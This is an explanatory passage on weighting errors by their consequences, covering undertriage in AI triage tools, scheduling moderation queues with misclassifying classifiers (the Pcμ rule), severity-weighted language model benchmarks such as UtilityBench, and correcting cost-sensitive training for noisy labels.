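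A much higher undertriage rate does not necessarily mean a worse model. In *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 read completed triage conversations and chose a less urgent level than the nurse in 37.3% and 41.3% of cases. These rates cover patients at every level, not just emergencies, and treat the nurse's level as correct. Both models were less confident when they gave level 4 or 5 to a patient at level 1 or 2 than when they were right, so low confidence could prompt a human check. Most of the other models with enough of these errors to compare did not show this drop in confidence. ChatGPT Health's confidence score did not predict its mistakes either, once the researchers adjusted for differences between cases.

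### What an undertriage rate must state

An undertriage rate is hard to interpret without knowing which patients it covers and how many levels off the errors are. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools on 10,030 emergency visits. The better one undertriaged 13.1% of all patients but 67.1% of those at level 1. Nearly all of its level 1 errors were by a single level, so about 98% of level 1 patients still got level 1 or 2. The other tool, which added fixed rules to a language model, gave 45.1% of level 1 patients level 3 or a less urgent level. It also chose the same level every time in 20 runs on each of 40 cases, but this consistency did not make it accurate, as is also true of consistent rankings of pairs of patients.

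Any report of the undertriage rate must also define a miss and give the overtriage rate. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest may reflect a stricter definition that counted only potentially harmful errors. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, half of the 50 cases needed immediate emergency care. On such a test, a tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would have no undertriage but only 50% accuracy.

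For a chatbot, the report must also give the product version and date, the exact answer format, whether the model could ask questions and get replies, and how often the people or models scoring its prose disagreed. Those details make the finding about ChatGPT Health much narrower. In January 2026, when it had to answer by choosing a letter and could not ask questions, it advised care within 24–48 hours instead of immediate care in 33 of 64 answers about one asthma attack and one case of ketoacidosis.

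The number of different emergencies matters more than the number of answers. If a chatbot handles a random sample of 59 different emergencies without a miss, one can be 95% confident that its miss rate on emergencies of that kind is below 5%. Testing hundreds of variants of two emergencies cannot give that assurance, even if every answer is correct.

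## Content moderation queues ordered by an imperfect classifier

Mislabeling one post in a moderation queue can affect others, because a harmless post near the front keeps the harmful posts behind it online for longer. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, worked out how a social media platform should order posts for human review when it knows how often its classifier is wrong.

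In the model, users or automated filters flag posts, and a first AI model screens out those that are almost certainly harmless, which stay online without review. The platform assigns the rest to reviewers at random, so that everyone gets a similar share of disturbing material. A classifier then sorts each reviewer's posts into classes, such as hate speech against a particular group, and a rule determines which class the reviewer takes the next post from. The reviewer learns a post's true class only by reviewing it.

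Delay matters because a post can spread while it waits. Lee and colleagues cite the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, which the gunman streamed live on Facebook. The video went viral before the platform could intervene. In this model, a post keeps its label until a reviewer opens it.

### The cμ rule

The standard way to order such a queue is the cμ rule. The reviewer first takes the case with the highest c × μ, where c is the harm from each minute the case waits and μ (mu) is the number of such cases a reviewer could finish per minute. Researchers proved the rule optimal in the 1950s and 1960s (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022, *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*).

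Suppose one post does 6 units of harm per minute of waiting and takes 10 minutes to review, while another does 2 units per minute and takes 2 minutes. Multiplying harm per minute by the review rate gives a cμ of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 for the first post and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for the second, so the second goes first. The first post then does 12 units of harm during its 2-minute wait. In the opposite order, the second post would wait 10 minutes and do 20 units of harm.

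With equal review times, only the ranking of the costs matters, as in the earlier queue of patients. That is no longer true if each minute of waiting costs more than the one before. The generalised cμ rule then replaces c with the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more minute for the case that has waited longest in its class. If the marginal cost grows in proportion to the wait, a case's priority is c × μ × the minutes it has waited. A low-cost case therefore gains priority as it waits and eventually overtakes newer high-cost cases. How soon it does so depends on the sizes of the costs, so their ranking is not enough to determine the order of the queue.

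### From a middle group to the Pcμ rule

The cμ rule assumes that the reviewer knows each case's class. Suppose instead that 10% of posts are urgent and that the classifier has 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Of 1,000 posts, it labels 350 as urgent, but only 80 of them are. The other 650 include 20 urgent posts.

Van der Zee and Theil (1961), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification*, proposed a middle group for doubtful cases. A case joins this group if its probability of being high-priority falls within an interval whose limits depend on how fast cases arrive and how long they take to handle. In the example, suppose 100 of the 350 posts labelled urgent have a 50% chance of being urgent and the other 250 have a 12% chance. The 250 would be candidates for the middle group, behind the 100 but ahead of the 650.

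In *Priority Assignment Under Imperfect Information on Customer Type Identities*, Argon and Ziya (2009) showed that when each minute of waiting adds the same penalty, adding priority classes lowers the total penalty, and ranking every case by its own probability of being high-priority beats any fixed number of classes. But in their simulations where the penalty grew with the square of the wait, this ranking performed poorly, while two classes or an extension of the generalised cμ rule performed well. A likely reason is that ranking by probability ignores how long cases have waited, so a post with a 3% chance of being urgent can stay at the bottom for hours while its penalty climbs.

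The ranking also needs calibrated probabilities, so that, for example, half of the posts scored at 50% are urgent. In *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025) compared such scores with an earlier method for ordering medical images, which in effect gave each case one of two probabilities. They proved that finer scores put fewer pairs of cases in the wrong order, and that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the probabilities within each of the two groups vary more. They also tested this on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using a model trained on 110,204 hospital admissions. In simulated lists of 100 patients, the finer scores consistently reduced the penalty for delay, although the model used only each patient's age, sex and number of septic episodes.

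Lee and colleagues combined the generalised cμ rule with a correction for wrong labels. The uncorrected rule treats every post labelled as hate speech as though it cost as much as real hate speech. Their Pcμ rule (P for "predicted") instead uses the average cost of the posts that carry the label:

value of label l = (p₁q₁ₗc₁ + p₂q₂ₗc₂ + …) / (p₁q₁ₗ + p₂q₂ₗ + …)

Here pₖ is the share of all posts that truly belong to class k, qₖₗ is the probability that the classifier gives such a post label l, and cₖ is the cost of delaying it. The q values are the confusion matrix, expressed as shares of each true class. The rule averages expected review time in the same way, because it also depends on the true class.

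The average is the right value because the reviewer cannot tell posts with the same label apart before opening them. Lee and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the labels has a lower total cost when reviewers are busy nearly all the time and marginal costs keep rising.

### What a label is worth

Suppose that in the example all reviews take equally long, and that waiting costs 20 per minute for an urgent post and 1 for any other:

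| Label | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Average cost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 80 | 270 | (80 × 20 + 270 × 1) / 350 = 5.3 |
| Not urgent | 20 | 630 | (20 × 20 + 630 × 1) / 650 = 1.6 |

The urgent label is worth about 3.4 times as much as the other, rather than the nominal 20. If these weights stay constant and review times are equal, posts labelled urgent still go first, since 5.3 is more than 1.6. Different review times can reverse the order. If posts labelled urgent take 4 minutes on average and the others take 1 minute, the nominal weights give priorities of 20/4 = 5 and 1, but the corrected weights give 5.3/4 = 1.3 and 1.6, so the reviewer should start with the posts labelled not urgent.

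When all posts take equally long to review, the correction matters if the harm from each extra minute of waiting grows in proportion to the time already waited. Under the nominal weights, a post labelled urgent that has waited 5 minutes has a priority of 20 × 5 = 100, so it outranks posts labelled not urgent until they have waited 100 minutes. Under the corrected weights, its priority is 5.3 × 5, or about 27, and a post labelled not urgent overtakes it after 17 minutes. The uncorrected rule could leave the 20 missed urgent posts waiting more than an hour longer, mostly behind false alarms.

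The formulas of Lee and colleagues imply the following total costs for a reviewer who is almost always busy, with order of arrival set at 100:

| How the reviewer chooses the next post | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 100 |
| Urgent label always first | 84 |
| Nominal weights (20 and 1) | 80 |
| Corrected weights (5.3 and 1.6) | 72 |
| Corrected weights, with a middle group for the 250 doubtful posts | 70 |
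| True urgency known | 38 |

Even uncorrected labels are better than none. The correction reduces the cost by about a tenth, but perfect labels would nearly halve the remaining cost, so improving the classifier can help far more than improving the rule.

Accuracy is a poor guide to which classifier is better for the queue. The classifier in the example labels 71% of posts correctly. A classifier with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity would label 90.5% correctly, but the cost of waiting would be 77 instead of 72 because it would miss more of the urgent posts.

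Errors also do more harm when the stakes differ more between items. *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods* (2025) simulated schedules of 100 to 300 jobs whose priorities a classifier predicted. The harm from its errors rose strongly with the gap between the priority weights, and also rose with the number of jobs.

### A simulated queue of real comments

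Lee and colleagues tested their rule on CivilComments, a public collection of comments on news articles. At least ten crowd workers had judged whether each comment was toxic. The researchers kept comments that mentioned exactly one of five groups (white people, Black people, men, women or LGBTQ people) and divided them into ten classes, toxic and non-toxic for each group. They assumed that simple rules could identify the group, so the classifier, a small language model called DistilBERT, had to predict only toxicity. Its average accuracy was 88%, but it detected only 55% of toxic comments that mentioned LGBTQ people.

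The comments were real, but the researchers chose the review times and the penalties for delay. The penalty for each additional unit of delay grew in proportion to the wait, with a weight of 1 for non-toxic comments and 10 to 25 for toxic ones, depending on the group they were about. Toxic comments also took longer to review, up to ten times as long for those about LGBTQ people. In total, toxic comments made up about 18% of arrivals but about half of the reviewer's work.

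The benchmark was an "oracle" that knew every comment's true class. Averaged over 50,000 simulated runs, the Pcμ rule's excess cost over the oracle was about 30% smaller than the uncorrected rule's and 60% to 70% smaller than that of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose the next comment. This network was the best of 672 versions trained with different settings. The simple rule was also much easier to get right, since the network's average cost was 7.98 with the best settings but more than 60 with the worst tenth.

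The Pcμ rule kept its advantage when arrival rates rose and fell during the run and when reviews of non-toxic comments became slower. It also did better than the uncorrected rule when the penalty for delaying non-toxic comments grew with the cube of the wait, a case the proof does not cover.

Lee and colleagues then retrained the last layer of the classifier in 500 different ways and calculated the lowest queueing cost possible with each version. Among versions with an accuracy of 80% to 85%, this cost varied by up to 15% to 20%, and some less accurate versions had lower costs than more accurate ones. Choosing a version by its queueing cost reduced that cost by about 2% to 3% compared with training with the usual weighted errors. This modest gain depends on the assumed costs. Nobody measured how much harm an extra minute online does, so a platform would have to judge that before using the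 rule.

### Correcting for each group

Because the system knows which group a comment mentions, the confusion matrix in this experiment has separate error rates for each group, and the Pcμ rule corrects for them separately. The published rates imply these values:

| Group mentioned | Toxic comments detected | Toxic label: nominal and corrected value | Non-toxic label: corrected value (nominal 1) | Priority ratio, uncorrected | Priority ratio, corrected |
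|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 60% | 10 → 6.7 | 2.2 | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| Black people | 66% | 22 → 15.5 | 4.3 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Men | 69% | 12 → 8.9 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Women | 67% | 20 → 14.6 | 1.9 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| LGBTQ people | 55% | 25 → 16.9 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

The detection rates come from the validation data the scheduler used. The priority ratio compares a comment labelled toxic with one labelled non-toxic that mentions the same group and has waited equally long, accounting for review times. For comments about LGBTQ people, under the uncorrected rule, a comment labelled toxic stays ahead until the other has waited 8.4 times as long. The corrected ratio is only 1.2. In this group, about 15% of the comments labelled non-toxic are toxic comments the classifier missed, and comments labelled toxic take about three times as long to review as those labelled non-toxic.

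A platform that corrects only for its average error rates would miss such differences. Suppose sensitivity in the earlier example is 60% instead of 80% for posts about one small group, with the same specificity and share of urgent posts as elsewhere. Of 1,000 posts about this group, the classifier labels 330 as urgent, 60 of them correctly, and misses 40 urgent posts among the other 670. The group's non-urgent label is worth (40 × 20 + 630) / 670, or about 2.1.

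The pooled correction gives the group's "not urgent" label a weight of 1.6, about a quarter too low. A post with that label should overtake the 5-minute-old post from the earlier example after 12.5 minutes, but the pooled correction makes it wait 17. The group's "urgent" label gets a weight of 5.3 instead of 4.5. These errors nearly cancel out, so the group's posts together receive 97% of the weight they should. An audit of the group's average weight would find little wrong, even though the urgent posts that the classifier missed wait too long.

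Equal sensitivity would not make the pooled correction fair either. If sensitivity were 80% for another group but 20% of its posts were urgent, its non-urgent label would be worth 2.3. Emergency departments have a similar problem with patients aged 80 and over, who are at much higher risk than younger adults at the same triage level.

Correcting by group raises the priority of all 670 posts labelled not urgent, but it cannot pick out the 40 that are urgent. Other classifiers may find some of them. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models radiology departments where several AI tools each look for a different condition and move suspicious scans forward. A scan showing one of these conditions stays unflagged only if the tool for that condition misses it and no other tool flags it by mistake. If that tool misses 20% of cases and two others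 independently raise false alarms on 10% of scans each, about 16% of cases (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) remain unflagged.

### When sorting is worth a reviewer's time

An automatic classifier takes none of the reviewer's time, but a reviewer who skims the queue for urgent posts has to stop reviewing to do it. Sun and colleagues studied this trade-off for a single worker who can either handle the next case immediately or spend time sorting it first. Their sorting can also be wrong, and they value each resulting class by the average harm that waiting does to its cases, as the Pcμ rule does. They assume that each minute of waiting does the same harm to a given case.

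If all cases take the same time τ (tau) to handle, their results imply that sorting can be worthwhile only if

u < q₁ × τ × (r₁ − r₀) / r₀

where u is the average time needed to sort a case, q₁ is the share of cases that sorting labels as urgent, r₁ is the average cost per minute of those cases, and r₀ is the average for all cases. Sorting one case delays another by u minutes, at an average cost of u × r₀. In return, there is a probability q₁ of finding a case with an urgent label, which can then go ahead of an average one and save τ × (r₁ − r₀).

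In the moderation example, r₀ is 2.9, r₁ is 5.3 and q₁ is 0.35. If a review takes 10 minutes, sorting is never worthwhile when it takes more than about 2.9 minutes per post. Without sorting errors, the limit would be 5.9 minutes, so unreliable labels halve the time a reviewer could reasonably spend on producing them.

Even quick sorting does not always help. Sun and colleagues compared sorting every case with sorting none and found that sorting every case is better only when the workload is moderate. When the queue is short, nobody waits long anyway, and when it is very long, the time spent sorting makes it longer. It is often best to sort only when there are many unsorted cases relative to those already labelled less important. Across 1,200 scenarios, the better of the two fixed policies performed up to 38% worse than this flexible one.

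This applies to an emergency physician who reads through waiting patients' records before choosing one, or a radiologist who browses a list of scans. Sun and colleagues cite a study of radiologists that found the benefit of reordering the list did not always make up for the time spent searching it. This is not an argument against triage nurses, whose work they consider clearly necessary.

### A known and stable confusion matrix

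The correction works only if the platform knows its classifier's error rates. In *Robust Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling with Classification Models*, Dugois, Fagnon and Lucarelli (2026) show that a known error can be harmless when scheduling jobs of unknown length. If every job that a classifier labels medium is short, the label is always wrong but still identifies the short jobs perfectly. The researchers assume that the scheduler knows the exact confusion matrix for the jobs at hand, which they acknowledge may seem a strong assumption. They leave inaccurate matrices to future work.

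Some inaccuracies matter much more than others. In the moderation example, the corrected weights let a post labelled not urgent overtake a 5-minute-old post labelled urgent after 17 minutes. If breaking news doubled the share of urgent posts to 20%, the right wait would be 19 minutes, so these weights would still work well. But if people learned to reword harmful posts and the classifier's sensitivity fell from 80% to 50%, the right wait would be about 8 minutes, and these weights would keep missed posts waiting twice as long as they should.

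Lee and colleagues' tests under changing conditions are only partly reassuring, because they varied how often each class of comment arrived and how long reviews took, but not the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. The researchers list news events and coordinated floods of toxic content among the conditions that could make their estimates unreliable, and they suggest updating the estimates with data from the previous few hours.

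Recent data can also omit misses, as with the unopened messages in the clinic example. Suppose reviewers check all 350 posts labelled urgent but only 65 of the other 650, chosen at random. They will find the 80 urgent posts in the first group and about 2 of the 20 in the second. The classifier will then appear to have caught 80 of 82 urgent posts, a sensitivity of 98% instead of 80%. Posts that the first filter kept out of the queue do not appear in these data, so any harmful ones remain online and uncounted.

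A platform can avoid part of this problem by estimating the value of each label directly. The formula needs only the share of posts with that label that are urgent, which the platform can estimate from a random sample of them. In the example, the value of the non-urgent label is 1 + 19 × that share. The sample has to be fairly large. A sample of 65 posts would contain no urgent ones about 13% of the time, and the platform would then wrongly value the label at 1. With 1,000 posts, the estimate would usually fall between 1.4 and 1.8.

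Correcting by group requires a sample of this size for every group, and new samples whenever the classifier or the posts change substantially. The correction also relies on the reviewers' verdicts, so if reviewers miss the same coded insults as the classifier, the estimated value of the non-urgent label will be too low.

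## Language model benchmarks that weight errors by their consequences

Designers of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, can use severity labels to decide how much each mistake counts, just as platforms use them to order moderation queues. Most benchmarks report accuracy, which counts a slip in a practice algebra problem the same as a wrong drug dose. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty for a wrong answer.

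### How UtilityBench scores an answer

Half of the questions have a known answer and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that nobody can properly answer, for example because information is missing or a premise is false. The model may answer or refuse, and each outcome has a utility:

| | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
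|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | (not possible) |
| Wrong answer | −L | −L |
| Refusal | −C | +1 |

L is the penalty for a wrong answer to that particular question. C is the penalty for a needless refusal, after which the user may have to turn to customer support or another system. Lei and colleagues set C at 2 for every question.

The main score, UtilityAUC, starts from a model that refuses every question and adds its real answers one by one, most confident first. It averages the utility along the way and rescales the result so that 0 is the worst possible and 1 the best. The main comparison did not use the models' confidence, so its scores depend only on which questions a model answered and which answers were wrong.

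### More correct answers, lower utility

The table shows five of the 20 models. The shares of wrong answers and refusals, and the share of all questions handled correctly, follow from the published rates:

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | All questions handled correctly | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 15.6% | 22.7% | 91.9% | 76.8% | 0.823 |
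| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 18.4% | 9.7% | 86.6% | 79.2% | 0.813 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 25.1% | 14.1% | 79.6% | 70.2% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 22.3% | 2.7% | 62.4% | 68.7% | 0.730 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 30.6% | 3.4% | 76.4% | 71.2% | 0.668 |

Of the 20 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest accuracy on answerable questions but ranked 14th on UtilityAUC. The rank correlation between the two measures across all the models is only 0.18. Lei and colleagues conclude that stronger problem solving does not reliably lead to higher utility.

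Weighting errors by severity explains only part of GPT-5.6 Sol's low rank. Half of the benchmark's questions call for a refusal, and GPT-5.6 Sol answered 37.6% of them. Ranking models by the share of questions they handled correctly, regardless of severity, puts it even lower, at 19th. That ranking has a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by UtilityAUC, so a benchmark without severity labels would have led to much the same conclusion.

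Weighting errors by their consequences changes some comparisons between models. If every wrong answer carried the same penalty, whatever its size, Claude Haiku 4.5 would score higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores lower, so its wrong answers must fall on questions with larger penalties.

In the four models tested, reasoning before answering raised accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points but lowered correct refusals by 9 to 24 points. Changes in UtilityAUC ranged from −0.057 to +0.033.

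The models were not given L or C. The standard prompt told them to answer only if they had enough information and were confident. In another experiment, the prompt asked four models to consider the consequences of an error before answering, and three of them scored lower than with the standard prompt. Lei and colleagues take this as a sign that models have difficulty estimating the consequences of an error from a single question.

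### How model judges set the costs

Seven language models made the judgements used to set the error weights. A judge saw four questions at a time and chose the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on it. Two judges normally assessed each of the 18,750 sets, and others joined if those two disagreed.

The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each question a score η (eta) such that questions judged worse more often score higher. They converted the scores into costs:

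L = 2 × exp(η − median η)

The median cost is therefore 2, the mean is 5.1 and the range is 0.07 to 104.7. In the paper's examples, a question about which drug to give a woman with trembling hands has a cost of 14.6, and one about what two cocktails have in common has a cost of 1.07.

These ratios reflect how consistently the judges choose one question over another, not how much worse the harm would be. Weights of 20 and 4 mean that the fitted odds of a judge calling the first error worse are five to one. If every judge agreed that a broken wrist is slightly worse than a sprained one, the fitted ratio could be very large. The Emergency Nurses Association's warning about averaging triage levels also applies here, because the judges only put errors in order.

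To check the costs, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of choices about 1,500 of the questions. Their ranking correlated at 0.71 with the model judges' ranking. Two rankings with that correlation typically order about a quarter of all pairs differently. The agreement also appeared among questions from the same source, so it did not come only from both groups rating medicine above trivia. The check covers only the order of the costs, but UtilityAUC also depends on their sizes.

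Six of the seven judges were also among the 20 models tested. Lei and colleagues kept the rating of error severity separate from the scoring of answers, which prevents a judge from directly favouring its own answers but does not remove shared blind spots. A model that fails to recognise a dangerous drug interaction may answer carelessly and also rate the error as minor.

### Severity ratings in two safety benchmarks

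People who know a subject well can also disagree about the size of a harm. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested three models on 175 prompts about disability, such as a question about how a blind person can cook an egg. Four people with lived experience of disability rated how harmful each prompt was from 1 to 5, and rated its severity on three scales: how quickly someone would need to respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person.

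Agreement between raters, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.63 for harmfulness and only 0.43 to 0.56 for the severity scales. One rater's median harmfulness rating was 2 and another's was 4. Yet the raters ranked the twelve categories of harm in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99. Each category has at least ten prompts, so averaging removes much of the noise in single ratings. A system could therefore use the categories to order a queue of reports reliably, but weights based on the scores would differ considerably depending on the rater.

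The raters also gave their highest scores to the categories closest to their own disability. This is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.99, but even a small tendency to do this biases the labels. The team acknowledges that it had no direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing, so it may have underrated harms to those groups.

Kim and colleagues chose not to combine the three severity scales. A response can be severe on one scale and not on another, such as dangerous physical advice that may have no legal consequences, or an argument for denying someone the vote that may pose no physical danger. Anyone who needs a single weight has to decide how much severity on one scale equals a given amount on another.

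Models responded harmfully 51% of the time to prompts with a severity of 3.8, but only 17% of the time to more severe prompts, rated 5. Weighting a test by the severity of its prompts would thus put much of the emphasis on requests that safety training already covers. UtilityBench has a related weakness, because it attaches the penalty to the question instead of the particular wrong answer, so a dose that is 5% too high counts the same as one ten times too high.

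*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,801 harmful requests that combine an image with text and hide their purpose to different degrees. GPT-4o alone scored the potential harm of the openly worded versions from 0 to 10, and each disguised version has the same score as the open one. This keeps the labels consistent, but one wrong score can affect six versions of a request.

Human annotators agreed with 93.9% of the severity levels GPT-4o assigned to the requests (kappa 0.90). That agreement is much higher than in DisaBench, but the annotators' labels were combined by majority vote, which hides the differences between them. GPT-4o also scored the severity of the tested models' harmful responses, but the human check of those scores compared rankings and did not test the scores themselves.

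Errors in those severity scores would have little effect on the overall result, because Shi and colleagues give severity a small role in it. If every model's harmful responses had the same average severity of 60 out of 100, the top four models would stay in the same order. The leader, Claude 4 Sonnet, would fall only from 86.2 to 85.8.

### When a model should answer

A severity label can have a much larger effect when it decides what a model does. Suppose a question has an answer and the model's answer is correct with probability p. Answering has an expected utility of p − (1 − p)L, and refusing has a utility of −C. Answering is at least as good when

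p − (1 − p)L ≥ −C

Adding L to both sides gives p(1 + L) ≥ L − C, so the model should answer if

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L).

This is equivalent to the earlier threshold for action. Giving a wrong answer instead of refusing loses L − C, and refusing when the answer would have been right loses 1 + C.

With C at 2 and a confidence of 60%, two opposite labelling errors have very different effects:

| True cost | Labelled cost | Threshold from the label | Model's action | Expected utility | Best available | Loss |
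|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.40 | Answers | −7.4 | −2.0 (refuse) | 5.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.86 | Refuses | −2.0 | −1.0 (answer) | 1.0 |

Overstating the penalty for a wrong answer loses at most 1 + C, or 3 units here, because the worst result is a refusal in place of a correct answer. The loss from understating it has no fixed limit because it grows with the true penalty. Overstatements would still do more harm in total if they were more than 5.4 times as common as understatements. In the Kaiser study of adults, overtriage was almost nine times as common as undertriage.

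Either labelling error could change the model's action only when the model's confidence is between 40% and 86%.

When L is no more than C, the rule's threshold is zero or less, so a model should guess however low its confidence. This odd result applies to about half of the values of L at UtilityBench's default settings, where the median L is 2.

That advice applies only if the model knows the question has an answer. If there is a probability u that no answer exists, in which case a refusal earns +1, the threshold for p, now the overall chance of being right, rises to (L − C + u(1 + C)) / (1 + L). When L and C are both 2, a 50% chance that no answer exists raises the threshold from 0 to 0.5.

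### What noisy weights do in training

In training, the same labels determine which mistakes a model learns to avoid. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are severe, and the developer gives cases labelled severe a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 1. The labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which is better than triage nurses manage in most studies:

| True class and label | Cases | Total weight | Share of weight |
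|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, labelled severe | 90 | 9,000 | 13.3% |
| Not severe, labelled severe | 495 | 49,500 | 72.9% |
| Severe, labelled not severe | 10 | 10 | under 0.1% |
| Not severe, labelled not severe | 9,405 | 9,405 | 13.8% |

About 73% of the weight falls on cases wrongly labelled severe. Truly severe cases get 13% of the weight, compared with half if every label were correct.

The noise does this damage only because the weights are unequal. Suppose random errors flip a share ρ (rho) of the labels in each class. A case with a probability η of being severe then gets a severe label with probability

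(1 − 2ρ)η + ρ

The noise pulls every probability towards 50% but never across it. When both kinds of error have equal weight, the best policy is to flag a case if it is more likely than not to be severe, so with enough data the noise doesn't change any decisions. It can change them when unequal weights move the threshold away from 50%.

*Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (Tripathi and Hemachandra, 2019) gives an example in which each case has a 20% chance of being positive and the threshold is 25%, so the model should flag none of them. Flipping 30% of the labels raises the apparent chance to 38%, and the model flags every case. Its weighted cost on the true labels rises from 0.15 to 0.20.

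The training example is worse because even a case that is certainly harmless has a 5% chance of being labeled severe. With a weight of 100, an ideal learner would flag any case whose chance of a severe label is above 1/101, or about 1%, so it would flag every case.

### Correcting the weights

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to adjust the weights when the error rates are known. If a model should flag cases above a true probability δ (delta), it should use this threshold on the noisy labels:

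α = f + (1 − m − f)δ

Here m is the share of severe cases that the labels miss and f is the false alarm rate. In the example, α is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.0099, or 0.058. The weight that produces this threshold is (1 − α)/α, or about 16. The same formula shows what other choices would do:

| Labels and weight for severe cases | The model flags cases with a true probability above |
|---|---|
| Perfect labels, weight 100 | 1.0% |
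| Noisy labels, weight 100 | 0% (it flags everything) |
| Noisy labels, corrected weight 16 | 1.0% |
| Noisy labels, weight capped at 10 | 4.8% |
| Severe labels rechecked perfectly, weight 100 | 1.1% |
| Noisy labels, equal weights | 53% |

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a method that keeps the weight at 100 but changes the loss for each label:

corrected loss = [(1 − ρ₂) × loss if the label is right − ρ₁ × loss if it is wrong] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)

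ρ₁ is the error rate for cases that truly belong to the labelled class, and ρ₂ is the rate for the other class. In the example, a model that clears a harmless case wrongly labelled severe receives a penalty of 112. A model that clears a case labelled not severe receives a credit of 5.9. Since 95% of harmless cases bring the credit and 5% the penalty, the two cancel out. The drawback is that training becomes less stable as the error rates rise.

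Both corrections depend on accurate error rates. Natarajan and colleagues found that their methods held up fairly well when they misstated the rates, but they measured accuracy, which weights all errors equally. With a weight ratio of 100 to 1, misstating the rates slightly can greatly change which cases the model flags. If the actual false alarm rate were 6% instead of 5%, the corrected weight of 16 would again make the model flag everything. If it were 2%, the model would flag only cases with a risk above 4.4%.

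*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) estimates the error rates of noisy labels from the labels themselves. If simple ankle sprains are never severe but 5% of them are labeled severe, the false alarm rate is about 5%. The method needs some cases whose true class is practically certain. If even the safest group includes a few real emergencies, the estimate will be too high.

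The error rates must also be the same for every case in a class. Suppose false alarms occur in 20% of harmless chest pain cases and 3% of other harmless cases. With a weight of 16, the model would flag everyone with chest pain but flag other patients only if their risk is at least 3.3%. Natarajan and colleagues leave to future work errors that depend on the individual case. A developer can correct for each known group separately, as in the moderation queue, but not for biases that nobody has measured.

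Tripathi and Hemachandra use a different loss function that does not require error rates. Their guarantee covers only linear classifiers and errors that are equally common in both classes, so it would not apply to a language model trained on triage levels.

### Caps and rechecks

Capping the weights is simpler. A cap of 10 lowers the share of weight on false severe labels from 73% to 32%, but it also lowers the share on truly severe cases from 13% to 6%. There are still 5.5 false severe labels for each true one. A cap works well only if it is close to the corrected weight, and finding that weight requires knowing the error rates.

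Caps also fail for the most dangerous errors. If UtilityBench capped penalties at 20, a model with 90% confidence would answer a question even if the true penalty for a wrong answer were 104.7. Under the true penalty, answering has an expected utility of −9.6, compared with −2 for refusing.

Rechecking only the labels with the most weight is far more efficient than rechecking every label. In the example, experts would review 585 of the 10,000 cases and could remove all 495 false alarms. The truly severe cases would then have 48% of the weight, close to the 50% they would have with perfect labels.

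But this review can only remove severe labels, so it cannot recover the ten missed cases. If the experts wrongly downgrade 10% of the severe cases they see, sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. The review also doesn't correct the labels of any group whose severity the original raters underestimated. A random sample of 1,000 of the unreviewed cases would contain only about one of those ten.

Software can help choose which labels to recheck. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes ranking training examples by how strongly each one influences the model's prediction for that same example, since wrong labels tend to be outliers. The paper reports better detection of wrong labels in a set of 50,000 images in which the researchers had corrupted 10% of the labels.

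A rare but real emergency, such as a heart attack whose only symptom is jaw pain, can also look like an outlier. *LiLAW* (2025), which presents a method for training on noisy labels, reports that one of its scores ranked hard but correct examples highly along with wrong labels. The evidence for this is doubtful, because the score separated right from wrong labels almost perfectly by one measure (0.97), but its average precision with half of the labels wrong was 0.31, below the 0.5 expected from a random order. The 0.31 probably comes from a reversed ranking. The risk of discarding a real emergency is still a good reason to have a person check an unusual severe case before a developer deletes it or lowers its weight.

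### Equal weights are a severity judgement too

Giving every error the same weight is not a neutral way around these problems, because it assumes that a wrong dose and a wrong cocktail matter equally. Lei and colleagues prove that one system can do more harm than another even when both have the same accuracy and make their errors at the same points in their confidence rankings.

In the training example, weighting misses and false alarms equally would make an ideal model ignore a case with a 40% chance of being severe. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 100, ignoring that case has an expected loss of 40, compared with 0.6 for flagging it.

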